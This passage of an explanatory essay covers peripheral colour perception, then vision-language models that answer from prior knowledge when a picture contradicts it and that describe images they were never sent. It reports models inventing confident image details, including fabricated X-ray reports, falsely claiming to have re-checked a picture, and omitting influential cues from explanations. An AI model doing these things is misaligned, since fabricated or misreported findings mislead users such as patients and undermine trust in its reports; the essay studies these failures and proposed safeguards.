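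The experimenters then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had noticed anything different about the colours. There were 40 people for each size of circle:

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Almost a third of people missed the change even when the circle of colour took up less than 5 per cent of the display. The mildest change was missed by 83 per cent, but it left colour over a large part of the display. When the experimenters showed people the grey surroundings again and pointed them out, everyone could see them. In a second experiment, 20 people who were watching for the change still tended to miss it when colour drained only from beyond about 37 degrees.

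The eye's limits don't explain this. Tyler (2015), in *Peripheral Color Demo*, calls it a widespread misconception that people have little or no colour vision away from the centre of gaze. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, used a computer model of human vision to estimate how much colour people can pick up from natural scenes, and found no large difference in kind between the centre and the edge of the visual field.

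Cohen and colleagues conclude that our sense of a richly coloured world is largely wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because someone may see colours at the edge of a scene and not notice when they disappear, just as Dretske's viewer may see thirteen balls and not notice that one has been taken away. It is also unclear how the scene looked to people after the colour had gone. It may still have looked coloured, or it may have looked grey but they weren't paying attention to it. They may also have noticed the change and forgotten it, though the researchers think this unlikely for such a striking change. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the brain fills in colour at the edge, and *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a later review, still treats the role of memory and attention as unresolved.

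In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies the missing colour. Twelve people studied several scenes and later turned their heads towards a view that had lost its colour outside a central circle. Six had just seen a neighbouring part of the same scene, and they noticed the loss in a third of their trials. The other six had just seen a plain grey image, and none of them noticed. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. The result also seems to count against the idea that memory fills in the colour, since people with a fresh memory of the scene should then have been less likely to notice the loss. Their memory may instead have given them something to compare the grey with.

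### What confidence depends on

These experiments suggest that people are confident when nothing seems to be wrong, whether or not they have received a signal. A disc across the blind spot may seem a safe choice because no sign of an inset can come from there. When an object is behind a post, people can see a reason for doubt, and their confidence drops. If that is right, a witness's confidence is good evidence when any sign of a mistake would probably have reached her, as when she looks straight at a white sheet in good light and says there is no mark on it. Her confidence is much weaker evidence when the mark may have fallen on her blind spot.

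The wording of her report matters too. The people in the headsets said truthfully that they hadn't noticed a change. They didn't say that they had seen colour all the way to the edge, and their silence about that wasn't evidence that they had. Lichtenberg did make a positive claim when he said that he saw the whole sheet white, but he was describing how it looked to him, and he knew that there were two black circles on it. Someone who hadn't drawn the circles could have sincerely said the same thing and been wrong about the paper.

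Looking inward more carefully wouldn't help that person, because nothing about the completed white shows where it came from. Ehinger and colleagues could tell which disc each person had really seen because they had measured the blind spots and tracked the eyes. With a sheet of paper, the person only has to look straight at the place where the disc was.

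## AI models that answer from knowledge when the picture contradicts it

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Given a clear picture of a dog with five legs and asked how many legs it has, many of them answer "four", and they usually repeat this when the user asks them to check. A second look corrects the mistake about the vanished disc, but it helps these models much less. Unlike the disc in the blind spot, the fifth leg is in the data the model receives.

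### From pixels to words

As Fu, Bonnen and colleagues explain in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), vision-language models with published designs often have three main parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that connects the two. They answer a question about a picture roughly as follows:

- Software cuts the picture into small square patches. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
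- The encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers, which depends on the surrounding picture as well as on the patch.
- The projector converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words.
- The language model takes the converted patches together with the question and calculates how likely each possible next word is. It outputs a likely word, adds it to the input, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

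The language model has learned from an enormous amount of text that dogs have four legs. In the last step, it combines this knowledge with the information from the picture, and nothing in the design guarantees that the picture will have more influence on the answer. The encoder's output is not a neutral record of the picture either, because it also depends on what the encoder learned from many earlier pictures.

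Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that to answer a factual question about something in a picture, a model must first recognise the thing and then recall the fact. Counting the legs in a picture doesn't require recall, but recalling that dogs have four legs gives the right answer for nearly every dog. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models store overall information about a picture in their internal representation of the question's words. Such a summary seems more likely to include "dog" than the exact number of legs.

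We can ask whether a model sees the legs without assuming that it has experiences. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) suggests a workable standard. The model's answer should change when a change to the picture makes a different answer correct, and otherwise stay the same. It isn't enough for the answer to depend on the picture in some way. A model that recognises a dog and recalls "four" will answer "two" if someone swaps the dog for a chicken, but its answer still doesn't depend on the legs. Lichtenberg similarly took linen to be white because of who was wearing it.

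### Counting the legs of altered animals

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used image generators to give 91 animals an extra leg and to change the logos on cars and shoes, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe. They used code to alter flags, chess positions and game boards. People checked the pictures and rejected doubtful ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

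All five models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the main test was 17.05 per cent:

| Pictures in the main test | Correct answers, average of five models (2025) |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chess and xiangqi positions with one piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
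| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |
| Grids with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

The average slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because the illusion questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing would get half of them right. Without those questions, the average is 11.4 per cent. About three-quarters of all answers matched what the familiar subject, or the surrounding pattern in the grids, would lead one to expect.

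The illusions included Müller-Lyer's figure, and Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two lines differ in length. Across six illusions, the models were right about 78 per cent of the originals but only 24 per cent of the altered versions. Four of the five models tended to give the textbook answer to both. Measuring the lines doesn't change how they look to people, but knowledge of the figure seems to determine these models' answers even when the lines have changed. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better on the altered versions but got fewer than half of the originals right.

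Telling the models to look carefully made little difference. Average accuracy rose to 18.92 per cent when they were told to answer only from what was visible and assume nothing from prior knowledge, and to 19.75 per cent when they were asked to double-check. When Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models gave their most frequent answer about 93 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 91 per cent on average, but only 18 per cent of their answers were correct. Their consistency and stated confidence were therefore poor guides to whether an answer was right.

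Of two models from later in 2025, Grok 4 scored 17.71 per cent and GPT-5 scored 30.72 per cent. GPT-5 did better mostly because it got 85 per cent of the chess questions right, but it scored under 5 per cent on the animals.

### Models of 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (*CounterCount*, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both released in 2026. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part. For example, a rabbit might have two ears in one picture and four in the other. They kept most of the numbers small, because models count less accurately as numbers rise, and gave each question four answer choices.

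The models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, where guessing would score 25. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6 per cent on the altered pictures. People scored 98.9 per cent on ordinary pictures and 97.5 per cent on altered ones. Their scores come from the majority vote of 25 people on each picture, so individuals probably did somewhat worse.

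The difference between 17 per cent in 2025 and 49.5 per cent in 2026 does not measure a year's progress, because the pictures and questions were different. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before they answer, so the strongest models might do better in ordinary use. But switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

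In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones from the same makers, but in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested in 2026, the larger models gave it less often. So more knowledge doesn't always make this problem worse, though it clearly hasn't removed it.

### Whether the question is about the dog or the picture

One objection is that "How many legs does this animal have?" is ambiguous. Someone shown a photograph of a five-legged dog might reasonably suspect it was edited and answer that the dog has four. A model that interpreted the question the same way would be correctly answering how many legs the real dog has, rather than how many the picture shows.

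People did not usually take the question this way. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of animals for a fixed time, and those who had two seconds counted the legs correctly in 94 per cent of the altered pictures. But a model might interpret the question differently, so a better test is to remove the ambiguity. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent. If the models had merely misunderstood the question, these instructions should have removed most of the gap.

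In another control, Vo and colleagues put the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The right answer was always "no", but the five 2025 models gave it only 12 per cent of the time. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), however, reports that showing both pictures often helps with counting, though it doesn't fully solve the problem. It also finds that wrong answers about altered pictures often match what one would expect of the object.

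*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One question asks what colour the strawberry is "here" and another asks what colour a strawberry is "usually". The analysis covers only cases in which the model answered both correctly, so it shows that some models can do this, but not how often they do. It also shows that a question about the colour in the picture can be worded in a way a model understands. Ambiguity probably accounts for a few points of the gap, but not most of it.

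### When four is the sensible answer

Even if a model is trying to answer the right question, so to speak, good reasoning about the animal can give a false report of the picture. Suppose that before using any evidence from the legs, a model gives four legs a probability of 0.999 and five legs 0.001. Suppose also that the information from the picture is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. Then:

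- the odds of five against four start at 1 to 999;
- the picture multiplies them by 100, which makes them 100 to 999;
- the probability of five is 100 / (100 + 999), or about 9 per cent.

So the dog is still much more likely to have four legs than five. The fifth leg might belong to another dog standing behind it, or be a shadow. But the user asked what the picture showed, and if there are five legs in it, "four" is wrong. That question needs a different prior, which is how often pictures like this one show five legs. In a test where half the pictures do, the same evidence makes five about 99 per cent likely.

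The calculation also suggests why a second look may not help much. Two independent pieces of evidence, each favouring five legs by 100 to 1, would raise the probability of five legs to about 91 per cent. But two looks at the same picture aren't independent, because a shadow that could pass for a leg at the first look could do so again at the second.

Nobody has shown that vision-language models carry out this calculation, but some of their errors fit it. In the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with a part removed and 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. In ordinary photographs one leg often hides another, so three visible legs are weak evidence that an animal has only three, while five are much harder to reconcile with the usual four. A simpler explanation is that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added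 one.

People also rely more on what they know when they have less evidence. When Vo and colleagues showed pictures for a fifth of a second, people got half of the altered animals right, and 34 per cent of answers gave the usual number. With two seconds, the share giving the usual number fell to 5 per cent. The memory colour of a grey banana may reflect a similar weighing of signal against expectation.

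In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number of legs for every altered animal, just as it gave the right number for the ordinary ones. A vet told "four" would have learned only that the model had recognised a mammal. If she then treated the answer as further evidence alongside her own knowledge that dogs have four legs, she would be counting the same knowledge twice. Jill made much the same mistake when she took Jack's face as new support for her suspicion.

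### Where the fifth leg gets lost

A wrong answer or a misleading explanation can result from at least three different faults:

- The encoder never recorded the fifth leg, or recorded it too poorly for anything later to use.
- The encoder recorded it, but the language model didn't use it.
- The model used it, but then misreported what its answer was based on.

If the encoder never recorded the leg, the model has poor vision and answers from knowledge only because it has nothing better to use. Alzahrani and colleagues argue against this explanation because 77 per cent of the wrong answers about altered pictures gave the usual number. They reason that if the models simply couldn't count, the errors would have been spread over several numbers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because in the worked example a model that received no information about the legs would also answer "four" every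 time. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether it failed to record the evidence or recorded it but didn't use it.

In 2025, Fu and colleagues compared several open vision-language models with their own image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers. One task uses two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. The first has one dot on it and the second has four, and the task is to choose which of the four marks the same place as the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the place under the first dot with its numbers for the place under each of the four, and chose the closest match. With an encoder called DINOv2, this gave the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time. A complete vision-language model using the same encoder was right only 17 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected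 from guessing.

The pattern held for all six tasks and all four encoders in the main experiment. On the task of judging which of two objects was nearer to the camera, for instance, a direct reading from DINOv2 scored 88.7 per cent and the complete model scored 65.3 per cent. The direct reading required some training for this task, but for most of the other tasks it used the encoder's numbers as they were.

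Fu and colleagues then looked for the place where the information was lost:

- They repeated the direct readings after the projector and at successive stages of the language model. Most of the information was still there, though some of it dropped sharply at the last stage.
- They trained a short addition to the question on 1,000 examples, in case the wording was to blame. Accuracy improved only a little.
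- They trained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of values each time. Training the language model helped most in most tasks.

This is good evidence that the language model was failing to use information it had. But the main experiments used a language model from 2023, so the gap may be a different size in current systems. The tasks also don't test cases where knowledge contradicts the picture, since nobody knows in advance which dot is correct. Evidently, a model can fail to use information in its encoder even without a strong expectation interfering.

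Vo and colleagues used a similar method to study leg counting in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the numbers produced by the encoder, and it scored 95.26 per cent. A classifier that used numbers from the last stage of the language model still scored 89.08 per cent. The complete model scored 49.71 per cent because it answered "four" to nearly everything, including 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals.

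The five-legged animals came from an extra round of image editing, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing rather than the extra leg. A similar result with four or five plain rectangles makes this less likely. The classifier was right 99.42 per cent of the time, and the complete model 65.52 per cent. The model had no prior knowledge of how many rectangles to expect, so expectation explains only part of its trouble with counting.

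Other experiments change how the language model uses the picture without changing the picture itself. Attention is how a language model gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, report that highlighting the relevant regions improved accuracy in four families of models. Accuracy also rose when Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention to the parts that the model had to count, so the models must already have had some usable visual evidence. But the average gain over 14 models was only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, whereas altering the pictures had lowered their accuracy by 42 points. Attention to the right place isn't always enough. In one example from Vo and colleagues, a model attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but still answered "4".

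### How much is poor eyesight

Poor eyesight probably accounts for much of the rest. In 2025, the five models got 17.57 per cent of the questions about shoe logos right but only 0.44 per cent of those about car logos, which are usually much smaller in the picture. Low resolution doesn't seem to be the main cause, since tripling the images' width raised average accuracy only from 15.43 to 18.28 per cent. But a sharper image doesn't guarantee a better encoding. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with hidden content that models recognised only when the pictures were shrunk, and attributes this to background detail in the full-size encoding that masked the overall shape.

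The effects of knowledge and vision are hard to separate when a change to the picture affects both. In the 2025 tests, removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent. This may have made the subject harder to recognise, but it also left less clutter around the parts to be counted. When Alzahrani and colleagues kept those parts sharp and blurred everything else, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. Viewers could still often recognise an animal from its legs, so the small gain doesn't rule out a larger effect of recognition.

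Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers in which o4-mini gave the usual number fell from 97 to 13 per cent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent. Most of its answers were now wrong in some other way, so removing the expectation hadn't enabled it to count the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 60.8 per cent, which suggests that expectation had been a much larger part of its problem. Outsiders can't inspect either model's encoder, so they have to infer the causes of the errors from answers like these.

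Training can help with both faults. Molmo, an open model that can point to the things it counts, got 83 to 90 per cent of the altered animals right when it pointed, depending on its size, so the pictures were not too hard for a vision-language model. Reducing the language model's influence in general would be riskier. Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can also make up for weaknesses in the encoder's output.

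The third fault, where a model uses the picture but misreports how it reached its answer, doesn't show up in a score, because the answer may be right. Research cited in *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) found that models' explanations often omit the cues that influenced their answers, and mention cues in images even less often than cues in text. Some models also claim to have re-examined a picture when they have not, so "I checked again and there are four legs" may be only another likely sentence. One could test this by secretly replacing the picture, after the first answer and before the check, with one in which the model normally counts a different number of legs. If the model still reported checking and finding four, its claim to have looked again would be hard to believe.

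## AI models that describe images they were not given

Sending a question with no picture at all is a blunter test than replacing the picture. OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a standard set of test questions about charts, and counted how often its models still answered confidently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the earlier model o3 did so 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time.

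Even without the charts, the models could infer a good deal from the questions. Asking about a chart implies that there is one. Some of the questions also restricted the form of the answer, and OpenAI later gave "Only output an integer" as an example. From an instruction like this, a model can infer that the answer is a whole number, and it can't say that the chart is missing without breaking the instruction. OpenAI counted attempted answers whether or not they were correct, so these rates don't show how often the models could have guessed correctly.

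OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model, describes training that may explain the improvement. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, including questions about images that OpenAI had removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The chart test closely resembles these tasks. AbstentionBench tests more broadly whether a model declines questions that nobody could properly answer, such as those missing essential information. The gain there was much smaller, with GPT-5 declining 53 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44 per cent for o3. GPT-5 seems to have learned more about missing images than about missing information in general.

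The improvement did not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave these rates for answering without the chart:

| Questions with the chart removed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules about the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient rules | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes the rise partly to GPT-5.2 following instructions more strictly, so that it gave an integer when the prompt demanded only an integer. This is a fair explanation of the first row, but the rate also rose by 20 points when the rules were lenient. Both of GPT-5.1's rates are far above the 9 per cent for GPT-5, so either the newer model did worse or OpenAI had changed the test. Although GPT-5.2 was less honest than GPT-5.1 about missing pictures, the share of replies in ordinary use that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 7.7 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 1.6 per cent with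 GPT-5.2.

How OpenAI's later models do is less clear. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on health questions GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is encouraging, but it is a company's description of its own product, not a test with the images removed.

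### Two hundred questions and no pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds, number plates and paintings. They sent the questions to models from several companies without any images. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was not given and expresses no doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. In some cases a company's newest model did worse than its older ones.

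The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings, Gemini 3 Pro the polar ice cap of Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the craters of the Moon. Detail normally makes a witness more believable, because a person who has seen a number plate can give the number and one who hasn't usually can't. These models could supply the detail with or without an image. Their disagreement is more informative, since three models given the same photograph of Saturn would probably have agreed. But agreement wouldn't prove there was a photograph, because some questions have an obvious default answer.

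The 60 per cent figure needs careful reading because GPT-5, which judged the answers, counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. A short answer such as "a plaque" would therefore count even if it described nothing. The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Adding that instruction to make a model more careful may therefore have the opposite effect if the image fails to arrive.

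For the medical cases, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image:

- a chest X-ray;
- a brain scan;
- an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity;
- a pathology slide;
- a photograph of a mole.

"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model leans towards alarming interpretations. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it falsely stated that there was one attachment, and people who ask for a final diagnosis of a mole are often already worried about it.

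When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had sent, GPT-5 wrote a report in the usual format and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. If a sick patient's upload fails, an invented normal result like this may keep them at home, which could do as much harm as an invented heart attack that might send a healthy person to hospital. Both mistakes are hard to catch because the report reads like one based on a real image.

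### How much of a score needs no picture

Models can also answer correctly without a picture. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known visual benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them to get a "mirage score". The models averaged 70 to 80 per cent. Scores on single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

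The mirage score is misleading because it takes no account of lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70 per cent with the images and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71 per cent, although it had learned nothing from the text. It is better to subtract the score expected from guessing first:

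share that needs no image = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Take a hypothetical model that gets 80 per cent of four-option questions right with images and 60 per cent without them. Chance is 25 per cent, so the calculation is:

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35 / 55 ≈ 64 per cent

The mirage score would be 75 per cent. The reason for subtracting chance is clearest if we assume that the model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks an answer at random. To score 60 out of 100, it must answer about 47 questions without guessing and get about 13 of the rest right by chance. To score 80, it must answer about 73 without guessing, and 47 is 64 per cent of 73.

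Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to make this correction for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers clinical images, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects. The last column is calculated on the assumption that every question in MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM has five options and every question in MMMU-Pro has four.

| Benchmark and model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage score | Share above chance that needs no image |
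|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
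| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected shares are still large, but well below the headline figures. They also undermine one of the paper's strongest claims, that for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than what the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added about 37 points to an image-free score of 32 on MicroVQA, and 40 points to an image-free score of 38 on MedXpertQA-MM. However, the counts may come from a different run.

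Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them, as one would want from a model that relies on the images it is given. But it may also have scored low without images because it often replied that no image was attached, which earns no marks even if the model could have guessed well. In that case, the calculation underestimates how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

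### Whether the answer follows the picture

A share of 64 per cent doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture in 64 per cent of the cases where it had one. A doctor may be able to guess from a patient's age and symptoms that he has pneumonia, but still use the X-ray to diagnose it. Taking the X-ray away shows only that she could have made the diagnosis without it.

Imagine two models that both score 80 per cent with pictures and 60 per cent without. One answers from the text whenever the text suggests an answer, and uses the picture only for the remaining questions. The other answers from the picture whenever there is one, and from the text otherwise. An experimenter can't tell the models apart by these scores, but can do so by keeping the questions and replacing every picture with one that makes a different answer correct. The model that answers from the picture should still score about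 80 per cent, while the one that favours the text will repeat many of its old answers, which are now wrong.

Image dependence is the degree to which a model's answer changes when someone changes or removes the image. There are three common ways to test it:

- *Remove the image.* This shows what the text alone allows, and whether the model notices that anything is missing. It doesn't show what the model does when it has an image.
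- *Swap it for one with a different right answer.* This shows whether the answer follows the image, but not which detail it follows. With X-rays, the model might be responding to which hospital took them.
- *Change only the detail in question.* This gives the best evidence, and it is how researchers tested models with five-legged dogs. It is harder with medical images, because someone has to add or remove a fracture convincingly without leaving traces of the editing.

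A model can use an image and still give the same answer it would have given without it. For example, a model that counts the legs of an ordinary dog in a photograph will answer "four", and may well do so without the photograph. Asadi and colleagues write that systems whose outputs don't shift when the image disappears are "by definition" not relying on it, which is too strong for a single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares each model's answers with and without the image, and uses the comparison to label some of the answers given with the image as mirage-like. It then tests whether a probe can recover the label from the model's internal representations. The paper calls the label a proxy, since an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. A probe that predicted the label perfectly could therefore still be wrong about whether the model used the image.

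Asadi and colleagues provide better evidence, though they collected it for another purpose. To make benchmarks fairer, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, a method they call B-Clean. Only about a quarter of the questions remained. Luck could account for much of this reduction, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58 per cent of questions (1 − 0.75³).

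On the MMMU-Pro questions that remained after cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1 per cent with the images. It had got all of those questions wrong without them, so it must have used the images a great deal. On MicroVQA, its score with the images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent after cleaning, slightly below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Cleaning leaves behind the questions whose text points to a wrong answer, and GPT-5.1 may often have kept to that answer even when given the image. The remaining questions may also have been harder. One could test these explanations by checking how many of its wrong answers were the same with and without the images.

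### Why models answer anyway

A result on chest X-rays attracted the most attention. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. On new test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

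The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, writes that a result like this shows "something is deeply wrong". He is right about the benchmark, but the result shows much less about how vision-language models see, because the winning model could not process images. It had also been trained on thousands of questions of the same kind, an advantage over the radiologists. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

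The result does show that the wording of questions can give away the answers, in ways that may not be obvious to a reader. For example, if test writers tend to make the correct option longer, or seldom ask about a disease unless it is present, a model can learn the pattern. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table got 45 to 50 per cent of its questions right without images. Some models may also have been trained on the questions, since the benchmarks are public. Telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark the questions came from raised its accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which fits this explanation.

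A test of GPT-5.1 suggests that obvious clues don't fully explain how models answer questions about images they weren't given. Asadi and colleagues gave it the same questions without images, using two prompts. One didn't mention that the image was missing. The other said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that it works differently when it proceeds as if there were an image, and picks up patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. This is possible, but they tested only one model this way. The extra sentence also made the prompt less like questions GPT-5.1 may have seen in training, which could have made it harder to recall their answers. Either way, researchers who screen a benchmark by asking models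 to guess will probably miss some questions that can be answered without the image.

A model can answer some questions correctly without an image by guessing, but this does not explain why it describes an image it was not given. OpenAI attributes the descriptions to training that can reward an attempted answer but gives nothing for an honest refusal. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a model with a 25 per cent chance of guessing right gains a quarter of a point on average by answering and nothing by saying that the chart is missing. The fall from 87 per cent for o3 to 9 per cent for GPT-5, after OpenAI began to reward such admissions, supports this explanation, though the two models also differed in other ways. Asadi and colleagues add that training on images and text together may teach a model to skip the image, because it is rewarded for predicting the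 right words however it does so.

The missing image also leaves little trace. The patches that would have represented it are absent, and the remaining text looks like the start of an exchange about a real picture. As Dennett said of the blind spot, getting no evidence is different from getting evidence that nothing is there. But a model can detect the absence, since GPT-5 usually recognised that the charts were missing. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' chat products than through their programming interfaces, which suggests that the products contain some safeguard. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt seemed to disable that safeguard. So the models respond to claims about the image in the prompt, even when those claims are false.

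### Attempts to prevent it

Training can clearly help, but the figures for GPT-5.2 show that a company can lose the benefit within months, apparently by improving something else. OpenAI's two kinds of prompt distinguish a model that doesn't detect the missing image from one that prioritizes the required format. Whoever writes the prompt can easily fix the second problem by allowing "no image" as an answer alongside the integer.

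The software that passes images to a model could also count the attachments before it sends the question. This simple check would catch most failed uploads. It would not catch a blank file, a damaged scan or another patient's X-ray, because each of these is still an attachment. It also would not help when an image arrives intact but has no effect on the answer.

Asadi and colleagues recommend a supervising program that asks a model the same question with and without the image, and in different wordings, then compares the answers. If they hardly differ, the program flags the answer as suspect. They report that in a companion study this reduced mirages to zero in a system for heart images without making its diagnoses less accurate, although the separate models inside it still produced them. The result is promising, but it comes from the method's designers, and hospitals would need to see it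 repeated elsewhere. The program could also reject sound answers, because when the likely diagnosis is the true one, a model that has read the scan correctly may give the same answer as one that has guessed.

For benchmarks, the same group proposes keeping questions private or changing them regularly, and routinely testing models without the images. B-Clean is meant for existing benchmarks. The questions it removes depend on which models are tested, because each new model may answer further questions without the image, so scores from different cleaned versions can't be compared. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, so a hospital that had chosen a model by its published score might have chosen a different one.

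## AI models asked whether they saw or inferred

Sending every question twice, with and without the image, roughly doubles the cost of an answer. Asking the model whether it read its answer from the image or inferred it from the question would be cheaper. Its reply would be a self-report, which is a statement by a person or model about its own states or how it arrived at an answer. Psychologists have tested people's self-reports for decades and found that people are often wrong about where their answers came from.

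### Reasons that people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

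In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the word pairs raised the share of answers that the pairs hinted at, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third said yes. But for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for one answer more than twice as many students reported an effect as were estimated to have been influenced.

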